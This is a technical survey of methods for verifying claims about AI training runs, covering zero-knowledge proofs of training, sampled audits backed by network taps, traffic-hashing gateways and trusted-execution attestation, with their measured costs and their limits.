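At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take 249,000 seconds, or about 69 hours on one GPU. This excludes the time to make the commitments, which took up to another 554 seconds per step. If the developer could reuse none of them between steps, the total would be up to 223 hours. Each step covered only one training example. With batches of 16, proving alone would take about 46 days if proving time grows in proportion to batch size. Because VeriLoRA doesn't fold its proofs, the verifier would spend about an hour checking them one by one and receive up to 233 gigabytes of commitments.

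Xia and colleagues measured VeriLoRA again and found that the time per step depends heavily on text length. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a step with a proof took 38 seconds with 64 tokens and 253 seconds with 2,048, which was 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as without one. Verification took 12 to 47 seconds across the models they tried, compared with less than 4 seconds in the original paper. The two papers share an author, so the test was not fully independent.

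It is also unclear exactly what VeriLoRA proves. Each layer adds its result to its input, so part of the gradient should flow back along that direct path, but Liao and colleagues' gradient formula has no term for it. If their code follows the formula, a valid proof certifies an update that differs from standard LoRA training. A verifier would need to compare f with the procedure the developer claims to have used.

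Akgül and colleagues, whose system folds the proofs, report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for LoRA on 2,048 tokens, so 1,000 steps would take at most 8.7 hours. It is hard to say how much of the improvement over VeriLoRA comes from the method, because they used two to four GPUs and, according to Xia and colleagues, did not report the size of their base model.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
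|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million parameters | under 1 second or tens of seconds per batch | not given | not given |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters | 47.5–328 seconds per image | 9 kB per step | 10 milliseconds per step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | 882 seconds per iteration | 1.63 MB for the run | 130 milliseconds for the run |
| SUMMER | recurrent network, 12 million parameters | 70.1 seconds per iteration | 165 kB for the run | 20 milliseconds for the run |
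| VeriLoRA | 3–13 billion parameters, LoRA only | 122–249 seconds per step, plus commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments per step | 1.9–3.7 seconds per step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | size not reported, LoRA only | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | 4–6 MB for the run | under 200 milliseconds for the run |

ZKAudit is the system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues.

### What a proof of a frontier run would cost

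None of these systems has been used to prove the pretraining of a model with billions of parameters. The time needed can be roughly estimated from the overhead, which is the ratio of proving time to ordinary computing time. The 70-billion-parameter run in the example takes about 4.4 million chip-hours. At the overhead of 11,100 that Xia and colleagues measured, proving it would take about 49 billion chip-hours, or 56 years on 100,000 GPUs. At an overhead of 5 × 10^5, it would take about 2,500 years on the same GPUs.

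Both figures assume that the developer proves every step, that the overhead stays the same for larger models and full training, and that provers don't improve. The second assumption is uncertain because pretraining changes all the weights, so the developer can't reuse commitments as in LoRA. Liang and colleagues needed between 124 and 142 seconds to commit to each billion parameters, or about two and a half hours for a 70-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Large batches would spread this work over many tokens. With 16 million tokens per batch, the run has about 940,000 steps, and committing to the weights would take about 2.4 million GPU-hours, roughly half as many as the run itself. Committing to the optimiser state would add about twice that. Proving the arithmetic within each step would still take much more computation.

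The weakest assumption is that provers won't improve. If proofs of training matched the overhead FlashProve achieves for inference, which is at most 95 times, 100,000 GPUs could prove the example run in about six months. The proof would still take far more computation than the run, but a state or a large developer could afford it for a few important models.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for agreements between states. These rely on security features in chips, devices that monitor data traffic or power use, and people such as whistleblowers and those whom inspectors interview. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are not one of the six. Even if they took little compute, they would serve only part of the purpose, because Baker and colleagues also want to establish that nobody is using known data centres for undeclared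 work or hiding other data centres.

### Proving properties of the training data

A proof that the developer trained on D is more useful if outsiders can learn something about D. ZKAudit makes this possible in two stages. The developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed dataset. An auditor then sends a function F, and the developer runs it on the same data and weights and publishes the result with a proof. F might check whether the data include a particular copyrighted work.

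In the running example, F could search D for passages that resemble questions in T. Unlike a Merkle tree, F can use any definition of similarity the auditor can program. The proof then shows that the search found nothing, without revealing D. However, the work grows with the dataset, and ZKAudit was tested on image classifiers and simple recommender systems. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of an audit at as little as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier, but searching 15 trillion tokens would cost far more.

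A developer who can choose the order of the training data could also try many orders and keep the one that makes the model behave as desired, without changing any documents. ZKAudit prevents this by sorting the commitments to the data and then taking the training order from a public source of random numbers.

Akgül and colleagues build rules about data into the training proof. The developer commits to a manifest that lists each data source, its licence and its processing steps. Counters in the proof track how much data the run has drawn from each source, so the proof can enforce a rule such as "no more than 10 per cent from source A". The verifier can repeat the batch selection or, if the developer wants to keep it private, check a proof that hides which records the run used.

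These proofs take the contents of the dataset as given. If the manifest lists a pirated book as freely licensed, the run can still satisfy every rule about licences. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit doesn't protect against data poisoning, the manipulation of training data to make a model misbehave. A proof can correctly show that the developer trained on the declared dataset even if that dataset contains poisoned documents. An audit function could search for such documents, but only if the auditor knew what to look for.

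### Proving the outcome instead of the steps

Liang and colleagues avoid the backward pass altogether. In their protocol, zkLLMPoT, the auditor chooses an objective L, such as the error in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable values. The developer commits to the weights θ. Only then does the auditor choose a set of test texts S, so the developer can't adapt the weights to them. The developer runs the model on S and proves that

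v = L(model with weights θ, applied to S)

and the auditor accepts if v is in the range. The proof covers only a forward pass, so it costs the same whether training took a thousand steps or a million.

Liang and colleagues estimate that generating a proof for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. They timed the main operations on synthetic numbers and added up the results, rather than producing a complete proof for a real model. An auditor would want more than 512 tokens, and at this rate, testing the largest model on 1,000 texts of that length would take about 36 hours on one GPU.

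Some claims about training have a measurable outcome. Liang and colleagues cite research in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's prediction error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. If a developer claimed to have done this but hadn't, an auditor who required an error of less than 1.1 would probably find out. The auditor would need to know beforehand what error to expect from an honest developer, and to choose texts that were not in the model's training data.

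However, the certificate, like any inference proof, does not show how the developer produced the weights, so it does not support most claims about training. A developer who used twice the declared amount of computation could still meet the objective. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

A 2025 method called optimum vicinity has the same strengths and weaknesses. It certifies that a model is close to the best possible one for a stated objective, and again the computation needed does not depend on the number of steps. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) certifies how well a model generalises to data it has not seen, and ties the result to a committed training dataset. Developers can use these certificates internally to detect overfitting, but in that setting their soundness depends on the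 assumption that the training was honest.

zkLLMPoT can also test for memorisation, which brings it closer to a claim about data. The auditor chooses a single document and the developer proves the model's prediction error on it. An unusually low error suggests that the model has memorised the document. An ordinary error does not show that the document was absent, because models don't memorise everything they train on. Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that tests of this kind can neither reliably confirm nor rule out that a particular record was in the training data.

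## Proving random samples of a recorded large training run

If proving every step of a large run is impractical, a developer could record the whole run and prove only the parts an auditor later picks at random. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove randomly chosen training iterations. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for proving the pretraining of models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Its proofs would keep the training procedure secret and cover the floating-point arithmetic the GPUs performed, whereas earlier training proofs cover a fixed-point version. Nobody has built the full system yet.

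### Recording the run

Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a specification of one complete training step. The specification lists every operation, the number formats, the order in which the GPUs add numbers, how the machines share the work, and the random seeds that decide which documents go into which batch. With H for a hash function and R for the root of a Merkle tree, the published commitment is

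h = H(H(specification), R(dataset), R(θ₀))

During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six tensors (tables of numbers, such as a layer's input or output) in every layer at every step. The developer publishes the roots in a hash chain, so it can't later rewrite the record of a step. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and 126 layers, the GPUs would have to hash about 35 gigabytes for every 2,048 tokens.

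All these commitments come from the developer, who could invent a consistent set of numbers for a computation that never ran. The design therefore adds a record the developer doesn't control. A large run spreads the model over many machines, which exchange intermediate results and gradients at every step. A network tap, a device that copies traffic from a cable without altering it, hashes these messages as they pass. A later proof must show that numbers in the developer's record also appeared in the traffic.

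In the stronger version, the auditor owns the tap. In the weaker one, programmable network cards in the developer's machines hash the traffic and sign the results. This needs less new equipment, but the auditor has to trust the cards' manufacturer. Neither version captures traffic between GPUs inside the same machine. The case for outside measurement is strongest when the developer is a state or has a state's help. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, attestations generated inside a data centre that such a developer controls are probably insufficient on their own.

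The developer must also be able to reproduce any value the auditor requests. Storing the weights from all 940,000 steps of the running example would take about 130 petabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest storing occasional checkpoints and replaying the run from them, or auditing a short stretch of the run at a time and then deleting its weights. If the developer can't produce a requested value, the auditor has to reject the run. If the auditor picked another value instead, the developer could hide a false step by claiming to have lost the evidence.

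### Checking one number

The developer must not know in advance what the auditor will check. The auditor therefore commits to a random seed before training starts and reveals it only after the developer has published the whole hash chain and the auditor has signed its end. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the developer has to prove.

The proofs come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which can prove that it ran a given program correctly. Running a training step inside a zkVM would take far too long. Instead, the developer repeats the step on its GPUs and passes the results to a public program in the zkVM. For one entry in the output of a matrix product, the program checks that:

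1. the row of inputs matches the root that the developer published for the layer's input;
2. the column of weights matches the root for that step's weights;
3. multiplying the row by the column, with the GPU's rounding, gives the claimed entry;
4. the entry matches the root for the output;
5. the same number appears at the right place in the hashed traffic, if the developer sent it to another machine.

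The arithmetic check works because a floating-point number consists of whole numbers: a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, which holds the digits. In the 16-bit format BF16, 1.5 is 192 × 2⁻⁷ and 1.25 is 160 × 2⁻⁷. The proof checks that 192 × 160 = 30,720 and that the exponents add up to −14, which gives 1.875. The GPU adds this product to a running total in the 32-bit format FP32, and the proof checks that it rounded the result correctly. Each multiplication and addition takes an estimated 90 constraints.

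The program recomputes the sampled entries one at a time. Sumcheck would need far fewer constraints, but it requires exact arithmetic, so it would reject a GPU's correctly rounded result. For one matrix product in the 405-billion-parameter model, checking 4,605 entries takes about 7 × 10^9 constraints, compared with about 5 × 10^13 for every entry.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a similar method for inference, in which the verifier follows a random path from an output back to the input and checks each value along it. The model's architecture is public in that method but can stay private in the training proposal, because the same checking program works for every model and reads the specification as a secret input. The auditor learns that the developer followed one fixed procedure, but not what that procedure was. To support a claim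 about a particular procedure, the developer would have to show someone the specification or prove specific facts about it.

### Three kinds of proof

A genesis proof ties the specification to real hardware. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset, and the developer runs one training step on them from the initial weights and proves that step. The developer in the running example claims that the initial weights were random, but this proof does not show that. Publishing the random seed would not be enough, because an auditor who doesn't know the architecture can't regenerate the weights from it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave a proof of where the initial weights came from to a later version.

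An in-training step proof covers a step the auditor picked at random. It shows that the arithmetic is correct, that each layer's output is the next layer's input, and that the new weights follow from the old weights and the gradient. The proofs for separate layers fold into a single file of about 200 kilobytes.

With an ex-ante attestation, the developer commits before the run to a limit that later step proofs enforce. It might promise to use no reinforcement learning, or to keep the share of documents that a public classifier flags below some level. For a compute ceiling, each step proof carries a running counter F:

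F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t  
F(t) ≤ ceiling

In the running example, a step on 16 million tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (16 × 10^6) = 6.7 × 10^18 operations. The counter would be at 6.3 × 10^24 at the end of the declared run, and the developer could train for about 1.49 million steps in total before the counter reached 10^25.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' claim that a developer cannot exceed the limit without breaking the proof system would hold if every step had a proof, since each step's counter depends on the previous one. With sampled proofs, enforcing the limit also depends on other checks. If the developer ran extra steps, the tap would count more rounds of communication than the record contains. If it trained a wider model, the weights would not fit the committed Merkle tree, and if it added layers, the gradients and traffic would not match the record.

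If the developer used twice as much data as it declared, half the training steps would have batches containing undeclared documents, and a random check of seven steps would find at least one such batch with probability 1 − (1/2)^7, or about 99 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an audit of the compute ceiling alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million run. The counter covers only the recorded run.

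### What random sampling can miss

Suppose that a fraction f of the entries in a tensor is wrong. A random pick lands on a correct entry with probability 1 − f, and k independent picks all land on correct entries with probability (1 − f)^k. The auditor therefore detects the deviation with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

To keep the chance of a miss below τ, the auditor needs about ln(1/τ)/f picks. For τ = 10⁻²⁰ and f = 1 per cent, this gives the proposal's default of 4,605 picks.

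| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance of a miss with 4,605 picks | Picks needed for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10⁻²⁰ | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 46,000 |
| 0.01% | 63% | about 460,000 |

So an auditor would catch a deviation in 0.01 per cent of a tensor's entries only about 37 per cent of the time. In the 405-billion-parameter model, a layer's output for 2,048 tokens has 33.6 million entries, and 0.01 per cent is about 3,400. A developer who falsified that output for just one token would change 0.05 per cent of the entries and escape detection 11 per cent of the time, even if the auditor had picked that tensor. Later layers would pass their own checks because they would process the false values correctly.

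The auditor's sample also has to include a step where the developer cheated. If the developer cheats in 1 per cent of all steps, a random sample of 1,000 steps misses all of the bad ones with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. But if only one step in a run of 940,000 is bad, the sample has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including it, and if ten are bad, it has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one. To have a 99 per cent chance of finding a single bad step, the auditor would have to check 99 per cent of the run.

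If test set T has 10,000 questions of 500 tokens each, a single step with a batch of 16 million tokens can include all of it. Sampled proofs are therefore good evidence about the bulk of a run, such as its total computation or most of its data, but weak evidence that the model never trained on T or on a few poisoned documents. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the protocol "detection-grade".

Even a small chance of detection may deter a developer with a lot to lose. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* uses a model by Aumann and Lindell in which a party that wants to stay undetected will not cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. At a 0.1 per cent chance of detection, that loss would have to be more than 1,000 times the expected gain to deter cheating.

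### Measured and estimated costs

Only some of the proposal's cost figures come from measurements.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training, 7 billion parameters | 1.6–8.2% overhead | measured on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% overhead | estimate; a prototype added 1.6–3.3% |
| Total training overhead, 405 billion parameters | 2–10% | estimate |
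| Proof of one full step, 405 billion parameters | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | estimate |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months, or mid-2029 | estimate |

Determinism is the largest part of the training overhead. Fixing the order in which a GPU adds up partial results makes some of its units wait for others. The delay is worst in the backward pass through attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, and it grows with the length of the text. Training slowed down by 1.6 per cent with 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent with 4,096 and 8.2 per cent with 8,192. The developers of Open-1B accepted a fivefold slowdown to get identical results on different kinds of hardware, whereas here the developer replays each step on the same kind of GPU.

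The estimate for the larger model is less certain, because Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 GPUs and the test used eight in a single machine. Large runs also often split each matrix product among the GPUs in a machine, which must then combine their results in every layer. The existing deterministic methods for combining them reduce communication speed by 64 or 89 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that even the faster method could add 6 to 10 per cent to the time per step, although they expect a smaller effect in practice because GPUs can communicate and compute at the same time. They propose a custom routine to avoid the slowdown.

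The estimated cost of the proofs also depends on how thorough the audit is. The proposal budgets about $326,000 for checks that mostly cover a single operation, with only ten covering a full step. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, or 14 per cent of the $100 million training budget. A "full step" in this estimate covers only 2,048 tokens. A batch of 16 million tokens is about 8,000 times as large, so the auditor would have to sample within each batch too.

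### Problems that remain

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and consider the backward pass the riskiest, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Their claim that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the computation in the backward pass, for a model with at least a million parameters is incorrect. Kaizen (from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*) and *zkDL* both cover the backward pass for networks with 10 million parameters. VeriLoRA covers it for the fine-tuning of much larger models, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work.

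Elsewhere, the proposal makes the narrower claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. That fits what Xia and colleagues report, which is that all the provers they measured first convert the model to integers or fixed-point numbers. Existing systems show that proofs can handle the backward pass, but nobody has tested whether they can reproduce a GPU's rounding throughout it for a large model.

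Matching the developer's record to the network traffic is also unsolved. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, splits tensors differently depending on its settings, and some messages contain partial sums that appear in neither machine's record. Developers could use a modified version of the library, add software that copies each message in a standard format, or persuade Nvidia to support a verifiable mode. Until one of these works, someone tapping the network can count rounds of communication but can't confirm the numbers in them.

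The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the developer would also have to commit to the choice of weights for each token and prove it correct, and the pattern of traffic would change from step to step. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text that it has just generated, so a proof would have to show that the committed weights and a recorded random seed produced that text. If another model scores the text, that model needs a verified history of its own. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as mathematics problems.

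Even an honest run may fail some checks, because chips occasionally make errors without reporting them. At the rates the proposal cites, one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, the running example would contain between 44 and 440 errors. Cankaya warns that cheating becomes safer if auditors excuse every mismatch as a chip error, and that an agreement will soon collapse if they treat every chip error as cheating. The parties would need to settle in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

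There may also be no version of the protocol that is both secure and affordable. In a funding request, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), one of the proposal's co-authors describes this as the most likely way for the follow-up work to fail.

### Recording traffic without a device that both sides trust

The developer may worry that an auditor's tap will leak its secrets, while the auditor can't rely on a tap that the developer controls. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a gateway that avoids this problem. It sits on the links between a data centre and the outside world, hashes everything that passes and sends the auditor only the hashes.

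The gateway contains processors from both parties, connected by optical fibre. Passive splitters, which divide the light in a fibre and contain no electronics, give each party a copy of what the other's processors send. The developer can recompute the hashes to confirm that nothing else reaches the auditor, and the auditor can confirm that the developer hasn't altered the hashes.

The developer could also try to hide messages in details of the traffic that the hashes don't cover, such as port numbers or the timing of packets. The gateway therefore overwrites details like port numbers with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. To generate the random numbers, each party commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them, so neither party can choose the result.

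Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but have not built it. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They argue that the components are already on the market and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The hashes are useful only if someone checks the data behind them. The auditor would pick hashes at random, and the developer would send the corresponding data to a secure facility that repeats the computation. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 picks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting at least one, by the same formula as before. Cankaya and colleagues leave the replay to later work, as well as checking whether the computation complied with any rules. They also assume that guards or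 sensors ensure the data centre has no other connection.

The gateway provides only indirect evidence for claims about training. Once the data are inside, a training run needs little outside contact, so the gateway would mainly help to detect the finished weights leaving. It could miss even those, because a model's outputs can vary slightly for innocent reasons, and a developer could use this variation to send hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak up to 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send the 140 gigabytes of weights in the running example in about eight hours. Deterministic inference would reduce the leak.

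Taps on the data centre's internal network would record the training traffic, and Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe the taps in a later paper. In Cankaya's own plan for verifying agreements between rival states, auditors would replay random samples of these records in isolated facilities to check them. They would switch to zero-knowledge proofs only if the proofs became the better option.

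## What a trusted execution environment certifies about training

An attestation from a trusted execution environment (TEE) identifies the training program, whereas zero-knowledge proofs and replay check the run's arithmetic. The verifier has to trust the chip maker. Producing an attestation takes so little computation that attestations could cover every step of a large run. How well an attestation supports a claim about training depends mostly on what information the program adds to it.

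### How attestation works

Intel's TDX, a typical example, puts a whole operating system and its programs into a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host computer can't read or change. As Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues explain in *PAL\*M* (2026), a trusted Intel module hashes the machine's software image when the host creates the machine, and this hash is called the measurement. A program inside the machine can later request a report. The processor puts the measurement and some data from the program into the report, then adds a code that nobody can forge without a key inside the chip. A separate Intel program, the quoting enclave, checks the code and signs the report.

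Intel vouches for the signing key through a chain of certificates, which are signed statements about who holds a key. The chain ends at Intel's own root key. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks for whoever receives the report:

1. The signature leads through valid certificates to the manufacturer's root key.
2. The measurement matches a reference value that the recipient trusts.
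3. The report contains a fresh nonce, a random number that the recipient sent with the request, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried to cheat such checks on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the measured program, a random byte of the report, or the output the report covered. Verification correctly failed in all 210 attempts.

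A matching measurement is useful only if the verifier knows what the program does. Anyone can build the program and calculate the reference value if the source code is public, but if the code is secret, someone the verifier trusts has to read it and vouch for its hash. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) provides for an endorser who certifies which properties each program may attest.

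Freshness is also harder to establish for training than for a live service. A regulator who asks about a run a year later can't have sent a nonce before it began, and would need other evidence of the date, such as a public log where the developer recorded the report at the time.

### Joining the processor to the GPUs

A confidential virtual machine protects only what happens on the main processor, but most training computation happens on GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia extends the protection to its H100 GPU, which the researchers worked out partly by intercepting messages between the GPU's components. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host's access to a protected region of its memory. Data travels to the GPU over a PCIe connection, where the host could otherwise read or alter it. To protect data and commands in transit,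 the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it.

Encryption alone doesn't show that the GPU at the other end is genuine, so Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip at the factory. At start-up, the GPU combines a built-in secret with hashes of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its reports. Five certificates connect this second key to Nvidia's root. Verification software in the virtual machine uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies the others. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.

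The GPU then sends a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a setting. The checking software compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes for that version of the driver and firmware, and rejects the GPU if any differ.

All this happens inside the virtual machine, so an outside verifier needs evidence that it took place. The checking software can be part of the measured image, or the training program can include the GPU's report in its own evidence, as PAL\*M does.

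Gu and colleagues also found that the encryption covers the contents of the driver's commands but not all of the bookkeeping around them, so a malicious host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some commands. They didn't show that anyone could change the result of a training run this way, but they also couldn't inspect how CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source computing software, protects its data. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

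These tests used one GPU. For machines with eight Hopper GPUs (H100 or H200), Nvidia offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to one confidential virtual machine. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. To improve speed, Nvidia removed the encryption on NVLink, the direct connection between the GPUs, so data sent over it are safe only if nobody taps the inside of the machine.

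Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, also has built-in attestation. Chantasantitam and colleagues expect their design to work on it, but they tested only a single H100. Gu and colleagues found signs in Nvidia's driver code that Blackwell can start its security processors in a different order, so a verifier shouldn't assume that a procedure for checking Hopper GPUs will work unchanged on Blackwell.

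Protected PCIe also covers only one machine. If the developer in the running example used 16,384 Hopper GPUs, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, it would need 2,048 confidential virtual machines and evidence for 16,384 GPUs and 8,192 switches. The virtual machines would have to check one another's reports and authenticate every message between them. Otherwise, an unattested machine could send gradients from undeclared data while every report remained valid. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest its share of the data, but they leave distributed training, including how to handle corrupted machines, to later work.

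### What the training program has to add

Without additions, an attestation report shows only that a particular software image started on genuine hardware. The program usually loads the training data later, so the report's measurement doesn't cover that data, and it can't cover weights that don't exist yet. The program has to hash the data and weights itself and put the hashes in the part of the report it controls. In PAL\*M, a training report covers the dataset, the settings, the model's architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the final model.

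The verifier can trust these hashes only if nothing else in the virtual machine can interfere with the program that calculates them. Jin and colleagues warn against letting software the TEE didn't measure run commands inside it. A training script that downloads a library during a run would create this problem.

Hashing the data is difficult because a large dataset doesn't fit into protected memory. It stays on a disk that the operator controls, so the operator could present the declared files for hashing and different ones for training. To prevent this, PAL\*M hashes each record when the program reads it. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order.

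PAL\*M solves this with a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers modulo a large prime. Take three records whose numbers are 12, 7 and 30, and the prime 101:

12 × 7 × 30 = 2,520 = 96 (mod 101)  
30 × 12 × 7 = 2,520 = 96 (mod 101)

If the operator replaces the second record with another copy of the first, the result changes:

12 × 12 × 30 = 4,320 = 78 (mod 101)

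The real prime has 2,048 bits. The program also hashes each record together with the position it requested, so the operator can't substitute record 40 for record 812. This took about 2.4 milliseconds per record of 1,024 tokens. For the 15 trillion tokens in the running example, it would take about 10,000 processor-hours, far fewer than the run's 4.4 million chip-hours.

The resulting multiset hash is not the Merkle root that the developer published. PAL\*M has a separate attestation for such cases. A program reads the dataset once, calculates an ordinary hash and the multiset hash, and signs both. A similar program could show that the multiset hash and a Merkle root come from the same dataset.

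### The chain of evidence in the running example

Attestation can support the developer's first claim, that it trained the model from random weights on D, only if it establishes every connection between the hardware and the released model. The table lists these connections.

| Connection | Evidence | What the developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Report to genuine hardware | certificates and revocation checks for every processor, GPU and switch | sign reports with a fake or revoked key |
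| Measurement to a known program | public source code, or a reviewer whom the verifier trusts | run a program that signs false hashes |
| Machine to machine | authenticated messages between attested machines | add gradients from undeclared data |
| Training data to D | hashes of the records as the program reads them, tied to the Merkle root | train on other data |
| Starting weights to a public seed | measured code that generates the weights from the seed | start from somebody else's model |
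| One session to the next | matching hashes of the checkpoint at the end of one session and the start of the next | replace the weights during a restart |
| Last session to the released model | a hash of the final weights that matches the public commitment | train the model further, or release another one |

PAL\*M's definition of a training report doesn't include the starting weights. This is harmless if the measured program always generates them from a seed in its settings. But a run on thousands of GPUs will probably fail and restart several times, so the program must also be able to load a checkpoint, and the developer could present somebody else's model as a checkpoint from its own run. PAL\*M's definition for fine-tuning does include a hash of the starting model. If every session after the first used this form of report, with a hash of the optimiser state added, the reports would link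 each session to the one before it.

The developer's second claim is that test set T was not in D. An attested program could search D for passages that resemble the questions in T, and sign the result together with hashes of D, T and the search settings. ZKAudit performs the same kind of audit with zero-knowledge proofs, but the attested search would run at close to normal speed. For the third claim, the training program could count its operations and add the total to each report. The count would again exclude any run on a machine that produced no reports.

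### The objection to start-up measurements

In *federated learning*, several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends the changes to a central party, which combines them over many rounds. Earlier systems ran this process in TEEs and checked a report when each participant connected.

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) argues that a start-up report reveals too little about the finished model, because the processor takes the measurement before training starts. If a hospital skips the step that removes personal information in one round, its start-up report won't show the omission. The report usually doesn't cover the dataset either. To connect the report to the final model, an auditor would have to repeat the training.

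Another objection is that attestation relies on secrets in memory. Researchers have repeatedly extracted data from TEEs through side channels, such as patterns in timing or memory use. An operator who obtained a signing key this way could sign false reports.

An alternative is an exclave, an environment that protects a program from interference but isn't designed to keep its data secret. The only secret is the signing key, which a separate security processor holds and no software can read. Each time a program in an exclave transforms some data, the security processor signs a record containing hashes of the inputs, the code and the outputs.

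An auditor assembles these records into a graph, in which the output of one step has to match the input of the next. If someone alters a model on its way to the central party, its hash matches no earlier output. If a hospital skips a step, the graph lacks a node. If a hospital changes its dataset between rounds, the dataset's hash changes. The auditor can also check that every participant used approved code and that the training data went through the required cleaning step. The auditor can do all of this without seeing the data.

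Exclaves need changes to AMD's proprietary firmware, which Guo and colleagues couldn't make. Their prototype instead signs records with a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip found in most servers. They acknowledge that this gives slightly weaker guarantees. The prototype reduced training throughput by less than 12 per cent.

The graph covers only the steps that led to the final model. A developer could train ten models, keep the best and withhold the records of the other nine without leaving a gap in the graph.

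A measured program can address the first objection by signing events as it runs. Duddu and colleagues describe a program that creates a pair of keys when it starts, has the hardware attest the public key, and signs each result with the private key. In their tests, signing took less than 5 milliseconds, compared with 23 to 32 for a new hardware report. If the measured code always hashes each batch and signs each step, we can learn much about the rest of the run from a start-up measurement of that code. Exclave records also combine a start-up measurement of the code with data from the run. The objection therefore applies to systems that check a report once and record nothing afterwards, rather than to start-up measurements in general.

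The objection about secrets is harder to answer, because a program that signs its own events has to keep the private key in its memory, where a side channel might expose it. PAL\*M avoids this by getting a report from the hardware on each finished operation. On Intel's chips, however, the quoting enclave also keeps its key in protected memory, and Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on other defences against side channels.

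Having the hardware sign every event also takes longer. PAL\*M took about a second to produce a combined report on the processor and the GPU. A step in the running example would also take about a second with 16,384 GPUs, so waiting for a report after every step would roughly double the length of the run. A report every 100 steps would add about 1 per cent, and the program could sign the steps in between with its own key.

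### Systems that attest training

Laminator was the first general framework for attesting properties of machine-learning models with TEEs. Separate programs attest the make-up of a dataset, the training of a model, its accuracy or fairness on a test set, and individual outputs. A verifier can combine these attestations to conclude, for example, that an output came from a model with a certain accuracy, trained on a certain dataset. An earlier version of the paper, *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, reports that training a small image classifier took 514 seconds and producing the attestation took 0.005 seconds.

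Laminator runs on CPUs, and the largest model in its tests had 15 million parameters. PAL\*M extends the approach to language models and GPUs. Chantasantitam and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and fine-tune models with up to 8 billion. They also used a formal verification tool to check that their protocol meets its security goals, assuming the hardware works as Intel and Nvidia describe.

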